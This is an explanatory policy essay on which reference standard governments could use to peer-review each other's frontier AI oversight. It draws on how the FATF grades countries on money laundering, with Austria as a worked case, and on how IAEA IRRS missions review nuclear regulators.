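# Which standard could governments use to review each other's AI safety oversight?

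## What a peer review of national AI oversight needs from a standard

In a peer review between governments, states examine how well one of them governs a field and recommend improvements. Governments use peer review for money laundering, bribery, tax, nuclear safety, environmental policy and development aid. Researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. A model built in one country can do harm in any other, so every government has reason to care how the others supervise their developers.

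A peer review would examine a country's AI safety regime, meaning the laws, regulators, institutes and working practices it uses to manage severe risks from advanced AI. To judge a regime, reviewers need a reference standard, an agreed text that describes good oversight. Governments have not adopted one for AI, though they have endorsed plenty of texts that might serve as one. Many of these texts were written with companies in mind.

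### How governments review each other

Peer review between states developed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the usual definition comes from its legal staff. Pagani's *Peer Review* (2002) describes a systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, meant to help that state improve its policies and meet established standards. The definition also describes the examination as non-adversarial and heavily dependent on mutual trust, as Bao and Hall quote in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*.

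A chapter drawn from Pagani's study, the OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), lists four elements that every OECD peer review contains: a founding act, such as a treaty article or a committee decision; an agreed set of principles, standards and criteria; particular actors assigned to carry out the review; and a set of procedures that leads to the final result.

The second element, the standard, can take several forms. OECD reviewers most commonly measure a country against recommendations and guidelines. They also use indicators and benchmarks, often numerical, and in some fields they check compliance with binding law, as under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. In later rounds, they frequently return to the previous report's recommendations. An AI text would therefore not be disqualified just for being voluntary.

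*Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020) divides the usual procedure into five stages. The reviewed state first fills out a self-assessment questionnaire, and in many reviews a team then visits the country. The evaluation comes next, and experts from a few other states often carry it out with help from the organisation's secretariat. The members then adopt a report. In the OECD's working group on bribery, which has 44 member states, everyone except the reviewed state must agree on the wording, a rule known as "consensus minus one". The report is then published, followed by a check on what the state has done about the recommendations. These later stages vary a good deal. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, only an executive summary is published automatically, and the reviewed state decides whether to publish the rest.

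In a mutual evaluation, every member of a group is reviewed in turn under the same method. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering rules for governments, uses the term for its reviews. It also appears in the OECD's *Procedure for Self- and Mutual Evaluation of Implementation of the Convention* (2001), which deals with bribery. Taking turns helps politically because, as the OECD explains to the public, no country need feel singled out when its examiners will later face the same examination. Members of the OECD's aid committee agree on joining both to be reviewed and to review others, according to OECD guidance for that committee. It would be harder to keep reviews reciprocal for AI, because developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and many reviewers would therefore come from countries that never face the hardest questions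 themselves.

### Inspection, judgment and sanctions

A peer reviewer assesses whether a state has adequate rules and gets firms to follow them, while a company inspector checks whether a given firm complies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction with examples from older industries. In forestry, certifiers working to the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council audit individual firms and their projects. In aviation and shipping, two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), audit states to see whether national regulation matches international standards. A peer reviewer may well talk to companies during a country visit, but would treat what they say as evidence about the regulator.

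Peer review also differs from treaty enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a breach of nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, whereas a peer review, according to the OECD, never ends in a binding judgment or a sanction. It relies on "peer pressure": formal recommendations, private conversation, publicity, comparison with other countries and the effect of all this on voters and officials at home.

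In practice the boundary is not strict, because other governments can attach penalties to an international body's findings. ICAO publishes how far each state complies with its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues report related policies in China and the European Union.

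### What the reviewers would be looking at

National regimes for frontier AI differ in their legal form as well as in their strictness.

- The European Union's AI Act puts a separate tier of duties on general-purpose models that carry systemic risk.
- California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents".
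- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).
- South Korea's AI Basic Act combines duties for high-impact uses of AI with safety duties for models trained above a set amount of computing.
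- China's interim measures on generative AI make providers of public services responsible for content, and require security assessments for services that could sway public opinion.
- The United Kingdom has no frontier statute and relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

The descriptions of the European and Californian laws follow *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own sample consists of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues reviewed the primary texts provision by provision and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Many of the governments had set up bodies to evaluate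 AI, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on the results.

That last finding shows why reviewers assess a regime's technical compliance and its effectiveness separately. Technical compliance is whether the required laws, powers and procedures exist. Effectiveness is whether they achieve their purpose in practice. A country with a well-staffed testing institute could score well if the standard requires only an institute, but badly if the score is based on whether test results ever change what a developer does.

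### Proposals to review states instead of firms

Two proposals from 2023 describe how an international body might review national AI oversight. One of them, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), describes an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It orders the options for monitoring by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle, bodies such as the FATF, ICAO and the IMO check whether jurisdictions have adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The most intrusive is for inspectors to detect and visit large data centres. States may be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring, which is a fair argument for starting in the middle.

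Trager and colleagues work out the middle option in detail. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions based on whether a state has written the international standards into its law and whether it can reliably enforce them. Domestic regulators would oversee the companies. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage for countries with leading laboratories, which would not have to risk losing secrets by admitting international inspectors.

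To back the certificate, participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In the stronger version, a state must adopt these restrictions itself to earn its own certificate. Enforcing an international agreement usually takes political effort, which each state would rather leave to others. Under this rule, enforcement is the default, and avoiding it takes effort. The paper acknowledges that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave, weakening or ending it.

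This goes well beyond the gentle persuasion of the OECD model, so the standard's text has to meet higher demands. The OECD warns that even ranking countries works only where the rules are clear and accepted. Otherwise the review can turn into a diplomatic quarrel over rankings. A government will presumably fight harder over losing its chip imports than over dropping a few places in a ranking.

Neither proposal includes the text of a standard. Trager and colleagues say their scheme depends on enough international consensus about minimum regulatory standards, which states and civil society must still build. They propose that governments agree on the structure of the regime within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players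 could found the organisation and arrive at shared standards through it. Ho and colleagues also leave standard-setting to their proposed body, and warn that setting standards tends to be slow while AI develops quickly.

States working against corruption took these steps in the opposite order. They opened their UN convention for signature in 2003 and agreed on a review mechanism only in 2009, after a dispute that Bao and Hall recount. One camp wanted no site visits, published reports or role for civil society, while the other thought a review needed all three. They reached a compromise, and the convention had already established what reviewers would assess.

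### Five tests for a candidate text

First, the standard must set requirements for governments. ICAO's standards meet this test because auditors can hold a state's aviation authority to them. The Forest Stewardship Council's standards don't, because they bind the firms that seek certification.

Second, the standard must be assessable. It needs criteria, which are single requirements stated so that a reviewer can say whether a country meets them. The African Peer Review Mechanism, in which African governments review each other's governance, has broad goals such as political stability and sustainable development. Those goals alone would not be assessable, since almost any government could claim to be pursuing them. The mechanism's founders broke them down into 91 indicators, described by Bao and Hall, that a reviewer can check.

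The third test is whether the standard covers severe risks. For frontier AI, these include help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capability, and models that resist correction or shutdown. The harm categories in California's SB 53 pass this test because the legislature wrote them for catastrophes. A standard assembled from typical national prohibitions would probably fail. Schwab and colleagues found that such prohibitions target what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do, which means enforcement has to wait until someone has done harm.

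Fourth, the standard must be accepted by the states that matter, above all those where frontier developers work. The FATF's Recommendations are the example to match. Carraro and Jongen report that the FATF and nine regional bodies monitor more than 200 jurisdictions against them. The Council of Europe's AI convention falls short as a global standard. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations, but none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, so China was absent. Helping to negotiate a treaty also seems to improve a state's compliance with it, according to research cited by Bao and Hall.

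The last requirement is that the standard be kept up to date as AI changes. ICAO meets it through standing technical panels that bring industry expertise into its standards. A fixed computing threshold doesn't meet it if nobody is responsible for revising the number. In 2023 Trager and colleagues offered 10^24 operations as an example of a licensing threshold and added that regulators would need to adjust it over time. California's threshold, enacted in 2025, is a hundred times higher. Developers use more computing for their largest models as AI advances, so an old threshold catches models that are no longer remarkable. Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so dangerous abilities can appear in models below the threshold.

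### From company duties to government duties

The addressee test matters because a developer's compliance with a text shows little about how well its government oversees it. Suppose a text tells developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. In one country, the only large developer does so faithfully and voluntarily, but the government has passed no law and has never seen the results. The company has met the text, yet a reviewer would learn almost nothing about the country's oversight. In a second country, the law requires testing, and a regulator can demand the records and has just fined a developer for skipping the tests. Oversight there has arguably worked, even though the developer failed to do what the text asks.

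Rewriting the sentence to begin "states shall ensure that" leaves open whether a voluntary pledge counts as ensuring, whether an authority must see the test results, and whether it needs the power to stop a release. Trager and colleagues sketch one set of answers, in which governments license frontier models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. California does not license models and would fail under that scheme, although its defenders could say that disclosure and incident reports serve the same end. But Trager and colleagues also want to leave governments free to choose their regulatory mechanism. A standard that allows this has to describe the required result precisely enough for a reviewer to compare a state that licenses with a state that relies on disclosure.

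Many countries have no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues write that these countries must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. They would make up most of the membership of any broad review, yet a standard about developers' conduct would give a reviewer very little to ask them. Criteria for these countries would instead have to cover matters such as whether the government can obtain a foreign developer's test results, whether it learns of serious incidents, and whether it could restrict a dangerous model in its own market.

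## The FATF Recommendations: a standard that yields ratings

The G7 summit in Paris set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, with the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries as its first members, according to the legal site LatestLaws. The task force issued its first Recommendations against money laundering the next year. The current 40 Recommendations also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

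The FATF describes the Recommendations, which are not a treaty, as principles that many countries have made a political commitment to carry out, with some room for each country's circumstances and constitution. Reviewers, whom the FATF calls assessors, give each country 51 grades, one for each of the 40 Recommendations and 11 for results. The FATF uses the grades to decide how closely to follow up, and it can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of its two public lists.

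Most of the 40 Recommendations concern what a country should have in law. According to a summary by the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2012), which coordinates national financial authorities, countries should identify risks, coordinate policy, make money laundering a crime, and have powers to confiscate criminal assets. Other Recommendations cover banks' duties to know their customers and keep records, supervisors' powers, and extradition. Interpretive notes are part of the standard, but the FATF's guidance papers are non-binding.

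### From a Recommendation to a grade

Under Recommendation 20, if a bank suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorist financing, the law should require it to report this promptly to the country's financial intelligence unit. This unit, often part of the police or the finance ministry, analyses such reports and passes the useful ones to investigators.

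Most of the Recommendation is about banks, but it is addressed to governments, which have to pass the law. To grade a country, assessors use a second document, the Methodology, which breaks each Recommendation into criteria. Recommendation 20 has only two. The first restates the duty to report suspicions promptly to the intelligence unit. The second requires that duty to cover all suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, whatever the amount. A country that required reports only above 10,000 euros would have a reporting law but still fall short on the second criterion. So would a country whose law left out attempted transactions, such as when a customer walks away after the clerk asks for a passport.

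The interpretive note to Recommendation 20 also requires the obligation to report to be direct. A government can't rely instead on the risk that a banker who keeps quiet will be prosecuted for helping to launder money. Changes to the glossary can also affect what a bank has to report. The FATF's record of amendments lists an October 2021 change that clarified which offences count as environmental crime, one of the categories of crime whose proceeds a country's money-laundering law must cover.

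Assessors record whether a country meets, mostly meets, partly meets or does not meet each criterion, and then decide on one grade for the whole Recommendation. Some criteria count for more than others, and the weight of a gap depends on the country. For example, a gap in the rules for casinos matters more in a country with many casinos. The Methodology uses four grades for technical compliance and another four for effectiveness.

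| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | How far the country achieves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent; needs minor improvements |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent; needs moderate improvements |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent; needs major improvements |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all or negligibly; needs fundamental improvements |

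"Moderate" effectiveness sounds milder than it is. It is the second-lowest grade, and it means that the country needs major improvements.

### Whether anyone uses the reports

Assessors judge effectiveness by results rather than by the laws a country has passed. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) describes the hierarchy of aims that the FATF set out for this purpose in 2013. The broad objective at the top is to protect financial systems and the wider economy from money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Below it are three intermediate outcomes, followed by eleven Immediate Outcomes, the level that assessors grade.

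Immediate Outcome 6, the closest counterpart to Recommendation 20, covers whether the authorities make proper use of financial intelligence when they investigate money laundering and terrorist financing. The Methodology splits it into "core issues": how far the incoming reports contain accurate and relevant information, how far the intelligence unit's analysis helps the investigators who receive it, and how far those investigators use it to find evidence and trace money. Assessors look at statistics and case files, and interview officials during the country visit.

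The Methodology sets no numerical pass mark, for example that one in twenty bank reports should lead to an investigation. A figure like that would be easy to check but also easy to game, since banks could raise it by reporting less. Without a pass mark, two competent teams can look at the same intelligence unit and disagree. Halliday and colleagues make this point about Immediate Outcome 1, under which assessors ask whether a country's own assessment of its risks is "reasonable". Assessors can test that in several ways, and once a team has picked one, it must still judge what counts as fully effective.

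### Austria's two sets of grades

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) led the most recent mutual evaluation of Austria. Its team visited from 16 June to 2 July 2025, and the IMF's full report (2026) is 394 pages long. The grades appear in FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026).

Austria did very well on technical compliance. Of the 40 Recommendations, the assessors rated it compliant on 14, largely compliant on 25 and partially compliant on one. That one was Recommendation 23, under which lawyers, casinos and other businesses outside finance also have duties such as reporting. On effectiveness, the assessors gave Austria one high grade, two substantial and eight moderate.

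Austria was compliant on Recommendation 20, which covers the duty to report suspicious transactions, and largely compliant on Recommendation 29, which covers the intelligence unit that receives the reports. But it was only moderately effective on Immediate Outcome 6. The FATF found that the unit lacked resources and had limited independence over its budget and recruitment. The unit also concentrated too narrowly on the underlying crimes, such as fraud, and did too little about complex or cross-border laundering.

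The same pattern appears in Austria's prosecutions. Austria was rated largely compliant on the Recommendation that makes money laundering a crime. But its authorities interpreted the offence narrowly, brought few cases and won penalties too weak to deter, and its grade for investigations and prosecutions was again moderate. A reviewer who read only the law would have missed these problems.

A country can also score better on an outcome than on the matching Recommendations. Austria was rated largely compliant, meaning it had minor shortcomings, on the two Recommendations about identifying the real owners of companies and trusts. It earned its only high grade on the matching outcome, because authorities and banks make good use of a central ownership register.

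Austria's earlier grades make the separation clearer. FATF's *Austria's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the previous evaluation, lists Immediate Outcome 6 as low. The country page, FATF's *Austria*, lists Recommendation 20 as compliant in both 2017 and 2026. The grade for using the reports therefore rose by one step while the grade for the law stayed the same. Austria also rose from largely compliant to compliant on mutual legal assistance, the formal help that states give each other in criminal cases, but fell from substantial to moderate on the outcome for international cooperation. I would not read that fall as proof that Austria now cooperates less, since the FATF changed its method between the two evaluations.

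Austria can be compared with Latvia, which was evaluated by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that applies the FATF standard to many European countries outside the FATF. Eucrim reports that Latvia, like Austria, was compliant or largely compliant on all but one Recommendation, but it achieved high or substantial effectiveness on ten of the eleven outcomes, against Austria's three. MONEYVAL placed Latvia in regular follow-up, while the FATF placed Austria in stricter "enhanced" follow-up. The technical grades alone would barely have distinguished the two countries. Different teams did the grading, though, so some of the gap may come from the assessors.

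Canada shows that a country can get a good grade in practice without a perfect grade for its law. After a follow-up report, the FATF (2021) raised Canada's grade on Recommendation 20 from partially to largely compliant, still a step below Austria's. In 2026 the FATF rated Canada substantial on Immediate Outcome 6, a step above Austria.

Worldwide, far more countries have adequate laws than get results from them. According to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek, a trade publication, 76 percent of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36 percent in 2012, while 21 percent were satisfactory on effectiveness.

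Austria now has three years to complete a list of Key Recommended Actions, including giving the intelligence unit enough resources. Peer review also relies on public pressure, and that began the day the report came out, when The Star ran a Reuters story, *Austria falling short in fight against money laundering, says global watchdog* (2026), that highlighted the intelligence unit's weaknesses. Technical grades showing adequate law on 39 of 40 points would have been unlikely to produce that headline.

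### How the FATF came to grade results

This system developed after 1990. The FATF revised the Recommendations in 1996, added eight provisions on terrorist financing in 2001, and thoroughly rewrote the Recommendations in 2003. Members reviewed each other during the 1990s, but there was no methodology shared with the IMF and the World Bank until 2002. A new version followed in 2004, and twelve assessor bodies used it in the FATF's third round of reviews, from 2003 to 2012.

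The third round covered much of the world with one method, but it disappointed many of the people who ran it. Halliday and colleagues, who studied the round with the IMF's cooperation, found that assessors had looked almost entirely at whether a country had the right laws and had set up the agencies and programmes those laws called for. This included some checks on practice, such as whether reports were reaching the intelligence unit and whether courts were convicting anyone. But assessors didn't ask whether the programmes made any difference to crime.

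In 2008, Mauritius received only a partially compliant grade for its supervision of financial businesses, partly because its regulations on money-transfer and currency-exchange firms were not explicit enough. According to Halliday and colleagues, the FATF assessment method did not lead assessors to ask whether such firms posed a high risk in Mauritius, or whether anyone was plausibly laundering large sums through them.

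The FATF changed course with new Recommendations in 2012 and a new Methodology in 2013, which introduced the eleven outcomes and their grades. It also accepted in writing that a country could be technically compliant but ineffective, or the reverse. Halliday and colleagues saw this as a major advance, partly because it left room for "functional equivalents", meaning a country's own ways of achieving what the Recommendations pursue by other means.

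The current version dates from 2022, and the FATF began using it for a fifth round of evaluations in 2024. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022) states that the aim is to focus on a country's major risks and to stop countries from getting credit mainly for lower-risk areas where investigations and convictions are easier. The round should take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds. The shorter round makes the grades more useful, because a ten-year-old grade for a police unit is weak evidence of how the unit works now.

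### Do the grades measure the right thing?

Halliday and colleagues also doubted that the grades were reliable. Some countries with high corruption and large flows of dirty money had received grades on core Recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. Assessments of Cyprus had failed to show the scale of its illicit money, which had apparently been an open secret for years. A large proportion of assessors had carried out only one evaluation, so they had little chance to learn what each grade should look like. Good data on money laundering did not exist for most countries.

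The three researchers conducted more than 65 interviews at the IMF and closely examined its assessments of Armenia, Germany, Mauritius and the Netherlands. Their sample was not representative, and they did not compare the IMF's assessments with those of other bodies. Their work therefore gives good grounds for thinking that the grades missed serious problems, but weaker grounds for thinking that one assessor body was systematically harsher than another.

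Later critics have repeated both complaints. *Glass quarter full*, by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, reported a view among experts that governments and businesses were still too focused on complying with rules, and not enough on clearly defined objectives. On fairness, *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of bias. Assessors can legitimately be harsher on governments that welcome dirty money, but not on countries because they are poor, small or non-white. If low grades cluster among poor countries, you can't tell from that pattern alone which kind of bias is at work, since poor countries may also have weaker police and courts.

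The FATF has responded to the complaint about consistency by adding a review. After members adopt a report, it goes through a quality and consistency review across the FATF's global network before publication. The FATF adopted the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February (FATF, 2026), and Austria's was published at the end of April. The reports on Canada and Türkiye, adopted in June (FATF, 2026), went through the same review. The review can catch a rating that is out of line with those given for similar findings elsewhere, but it can't supply evidence that the assessors didn't have.

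A related worry was that weak states would fail whatever they did. Many IMF staff told the researchers that a country without the rule of law and reasonably low corruption was very unlikely to meet the FATF's objectives. Grading countries on results makes this problem worse. The FATF's (2022) procedures for the current round partly address it by focusing the public lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system and by adding support for countries with low capacity. In June 2026 the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to its list for increased monitoring, and removed Algeria and Namibia after visits confirmed their progress.

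The most serious objection is that a good grade may not mean less money laundering. In 2014 Halliday and colleagues could find no serious research showing that countries with better compliance scores had smaller laundering problems. The outcome grades only partly answer this objection. A high grade on Immediate Outcome 6 would show that investigators use financial intelligence, which is much more than a reporting law shows. It is very hard to tell whether criminals launder less money as a result, because nobody has a dependable measure of the proceeds of crime. Halliday and colleagues warned that assessors without such a measure might go back to counting activities. I think this risk is real for any field in which the harm is hidden or rare, and severe AI harms are, so far, mostly rare.

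### What the criteria and rating rules add

If reviewers had only the text of Recommendation 20, they could agree that a country needs a reporting law and still disagree about whether a law with a 10,000-euro threshold was good enough. Under the criteria, the threshold is a shortcoming. The grade definitions give assessors a scale for how serious it is, and the follow-up rules set the consequences. In the fourth round, a grade of partially compliant or worse on Recommendation 20 alone was enough to put a country in enhanced follow-up. Only a handful of Recommendations had this effect, and the wording of Recommendation 20 doesn't mark it as more important than most of the others.

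Grading outcomes can be fair to countries that reach the same result by different legal routes, such as the states discussed earlier that license AI models and those that rely on disclosure. A list of required laws can't easily handle such differences. But outcome grades are fair only if assessors have enough evidence to judge results, and the FATF puts a lot of work into that evidence, with trained teams, country visits and reports of several hundred pages.

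Splitting the standard into layers also makes it easier to update, because members can change a definition or a criterion without changing the rest of the text. In June 2026 they amended Recommendation 6, on terrorism-related sanctions, so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid. Halliday and colleagues had complained twelve years earlier that the FATF took too little account of harm to charities and to people who depend on remittances. With a standing body and an amendable text, members can correct the standard, though not necessarily quickly.

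Governments' acceptance of a standard is harder to secure through drafting. The FATF's network covers most of the world, but Russia's membership is still suspended, which shows that sharing a technical standard does not shield members from their other disputes.

Governments drafting an AI standard wouldn't need all of this at the start. The FATF had Recommendations for 12 years before it had a common methodology, and for 23 years before it graded effectiveness. But it could add these later partly because the Recommendations addressed governments and set out duties that assessors could break into criteria.

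## The IAEA Safety Standards: a standard for regulators without grades

Nuclear regulators also review each other against a text addressed to governments, but unlike the FATF's assessors they award no grades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes Safety Standards. Since 2006, its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) has sent teams of foreign regulators to compare these standards with countries' oversight of nuclear power, medical radiation, radioactive waste and similar matters. The IAEA counts 149 missions up to 2024. Each mission produces a list of findings, each of which cites a passage in the standards.

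The IAEA Safety Standards deal with accidents and radiation exposure, and they generally do not bind states. They are separate from the IAEA's better-known safeguards, the inspections carried out under binding agreements to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material into weapons.

### Three layers of text

The Safety Fundamentals, the top level of the standards, state one safety objective and ten principles. The Safety Requirements, the next level down, set the conditions that countries must meet to conform to the standards, and use the word "shall". The Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the Requirements and use "should".

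The reviews are based mainly on the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), a 42-page volume of Requirements known as GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1). The Requirements specify who must act. Under Requirement 1, the government must adopt a national policy and strategy for safety. Under Requirement 3, it must create a regulator by law and give it the competence and resources to do its job. Requirement 7 makes the government responsible for coordinating authorities that share the work.

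Under Requirement 15, the regulator itself must arrange for the analysis of operating and regulatory experience, both at home and abroad. Operating experience comes from the facilities and includes near misses. Regulatory experience is what regulators learn from their own work, for instance that an inspection procedure keeps missing something. The regulator must also arrange for the lessons to reach other authorities and the companies it licenses, and for all of them to use those lessons.

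That leaves a lot open, such as who collects the information and how they decide what matters. A draft IAEA Guide, *Regulatory Experience Feedback Management* (2025), gives more detail for regulatory experience. Regulators should screen what they collect against set criteria, record why they kept or dropped each item, and name the staff responsible for acting on it. The draft allows for a "graded approach", in which effort depends on the risks involved, so a small regulator might need only a spreadsheet and a monthly meeting.

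Other volumes of Requirements contain duties for companies. The volume on decommissioning, for example, requires the licensee to choose a strategy for taking its facility out of service. In 2019 reviewers found that Latvia's regulations did not include this duty. They recommended that the government put it into national law, along with duties to update and fund decommissioning plans, and Latvia issued a new regulation in 2021. The reviewers could base a finding about the government on a company's duty because GSR Part 1 makes decommissioning a matter of government policy. A text written for AI developers might therefore be useful in a peer review, provided that another text made governments responsible for the same subject.

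### A mission from request to follow-up

A government formally requests a review, usually two to three years before the visit. Its officials then assess their own system. They answer sets of questions based on the Requirements, attach documents as evidence and draft an action plan for the weaknesses they find. The IAEA says this self-assessment usually takes more than nine months.

Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator meet the host to agree on the scope. A full mission covers ten modules, from the government's responsibilities through licensing, inspection and enforcement to emergency planning. A host can ask to leave out an agency or a type of facility, but it should justify the omission, and the mission then counts as limited in scope.

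The team typically has 12 to 21 members, most of them experienced regulators from other countries. Over 9 to 15 days, they interview officials, check the written evidence and watch the regulator at work, including on visits to the facilities it oversees. The host can correct factual errors in the draft report. The IAEA encourages publication but leaves the decision to the host. VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026) lists five recommendations and eight suggestions from a mission in May. VATESI, Lithuania's regulator, published the mission's report in July and will send the government an action plan.

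The IAEA suggests a follow-up mission two to four years later to check what the country has done. Latvia's took place in October 2024, as described in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024). Five foreign experts and two IAEA staff reviewed the findings from 2019 and closed 17 of the 23 recommendations and 10 of the 12 suggestions. Latvia had plans for the rest, but the team did not accept a plan as enough to close a finding.

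### How the wording shapes the finding

The layers of the standards affect what reviewers may write. The rules are set out in the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the service.

| Finding | When reviewers use it | What it must cite | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Something in the Requirements is missing, incomplete or badly implemented | A Safety Requirement | The regulator "should" do it |
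| Suggestion | The country could do something better or more efficiently | A Requirement, a Guide, another IAEA document or a commitment such as a convention | The regulator "should consider" doing it |
| Good practice | Performance is better than reviewers generally see elsewhere | The same range of documents as a suggestion | Praise, for other countries to copy |

If a country has ignored a Guide but met the Requirement behind it, reviewers can therefore only make a suggestion. This protects countries with unusual systems, because a team can't treat a departure from its preferred approach as a failing. Reviewers can still cite a Guide in a recommendation if they also cite a Requirement, as they did in Latvia when they recommended a programme to promote safety culture.

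The team on the 2019 Latvian mission also observed that Latvia had criteria for reporting events, but no systematic way to analyse them for lessons or share those lessons at home or abroad. Citing Requirement 15 and a paragraph beneath it, the team found that the regulator, the Radiation Safety Centre, should consider setting up procedures to analyse events, ensure corrective action and share what it learned.

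By 2024 the centre had added an appendix to its quality manual, with a table showing what information each process takes in, how staff analyse it and who receives the results. The follow-up team wrote that these procedures ensure a systematic approach. The report gives no example of an event that Latvia analysed this way and then acted on, so it is better evidence that the procedures exist than that they work.

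It is a little odd that the team made this only a suggestion. Requirement 15 obliges a regulator to arrange for analysis, and the team had found no systematic arrangement, so a recommendation seems easy to defend under the IAEA's own definition. Reviewers can't base a recommendation on a Guide alone, but they also don't have to make one whenever a country falls short of a Requirement. They still have to judge how serious the gap is, as FATF assessors do when they choose a grade.

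IAEA reviewers don't give grades or score effectiveness separately, but they can still say bluntly when oversight is not effective in practice. A 2019 mission recommended that the United Kingdom publish a single statement of its safety policy, and the government did so in 2021. The follow-up team closed that recommendation, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024). But the government also claimed in the statement that all UK regulators had enough money and staff. The team learned that some had cut back their oversight because of vacancies, and that the government had given regulators extra duties without extra money. The team issued a new recommendation, citing Requirement 3, that the UK government and the devolved administrations provide adequate resources.

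The reports don't offer a way to rank countries. The Latvian and UK reports both carry a notice that the number of findings does not measure a country's safety system and that readers should not compare numbers between countries. Without a ranking, outsiders have a harder time applying pressure, and a government that wanted to restrict trade with badly regulated countries would have no grade to cite. But the host also has less reason to dispute every sentence of its report.

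The IAEA does publish one figure that looks like a score. Follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 dealt with 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 percent of them, with individual countries ranging from 50 to 98 percent. The figure is encouraging, but closed findings aren't always fully resolved. In the UK, the team closed a recommendation about licensing a planned underground waste site although one of the two legal changes it called for was unfinished, and moved the unfinished change into a new recommendation. Across all countries, the findings that stayed open often concerned new laws or regulators' budgets, which a regulator can't fix alone.

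### Who writes the standards, and why states accept the reviews

IAEA staff and outside experts draft the standards. Committees of specialists from member states review each draft, governments comment on it, and a commission of senior regulators decides whether to endorse it. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, approves Fundamentals and Requirements. Guides don't need the Board's approval, so the IAEA can change detailed advice without reopening the political agreement.

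The process is still slow. The IAEA issued GSR Part 1 in 2010 and published the current revision, which incorporates lessons from the Fukushima accident, in 2016, five years after the accident. The draft Guide on regulatory experience was at step 11 of the drafting process, its second committee review, in October 2025 and had reached step 12 by January 2026 (IAEA (2026)). So regulators have had the current Requirement 15 for about ten years without a finished Guide devoted to the part on regulatory experience, though an older Guide covers operating experience at nuclear installations.

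Some of that time goes into disagreements about usefulness. In IAEA (2025), the table of member states' comments, Germany asked for a recommended set of categories so that countries could exchange their findings more easily. Another comment objected to passages that only repeated other standards, and the drafters replied that the repetition gave context.

States gradually got used to being reviewed against this non-binding text. In 2006, the IAEA combined several overlapping reviews of national regulation into the IRRS. Governments took part voluntarily, but in 2009 the European Union made peer review compulsory for its members through a nuclear safety directive, which it strengthened in 2014. Member states must invite an international review of their national framework and regulator at least once every ten years.

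The directive obliges states to be reviewed, but it doesn't turn the IAEA standards into EU law. The IRRS is a convenient way to comply, partly because the EU has helped to pay for it. NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* describes the service as the "preferred choice" of EU states, although the article draws on interviews with the IAEA officials who run the service. A group of willing countries could likewise bind themselves to regular review against an AI standard while the standard itself stayed voluntary.

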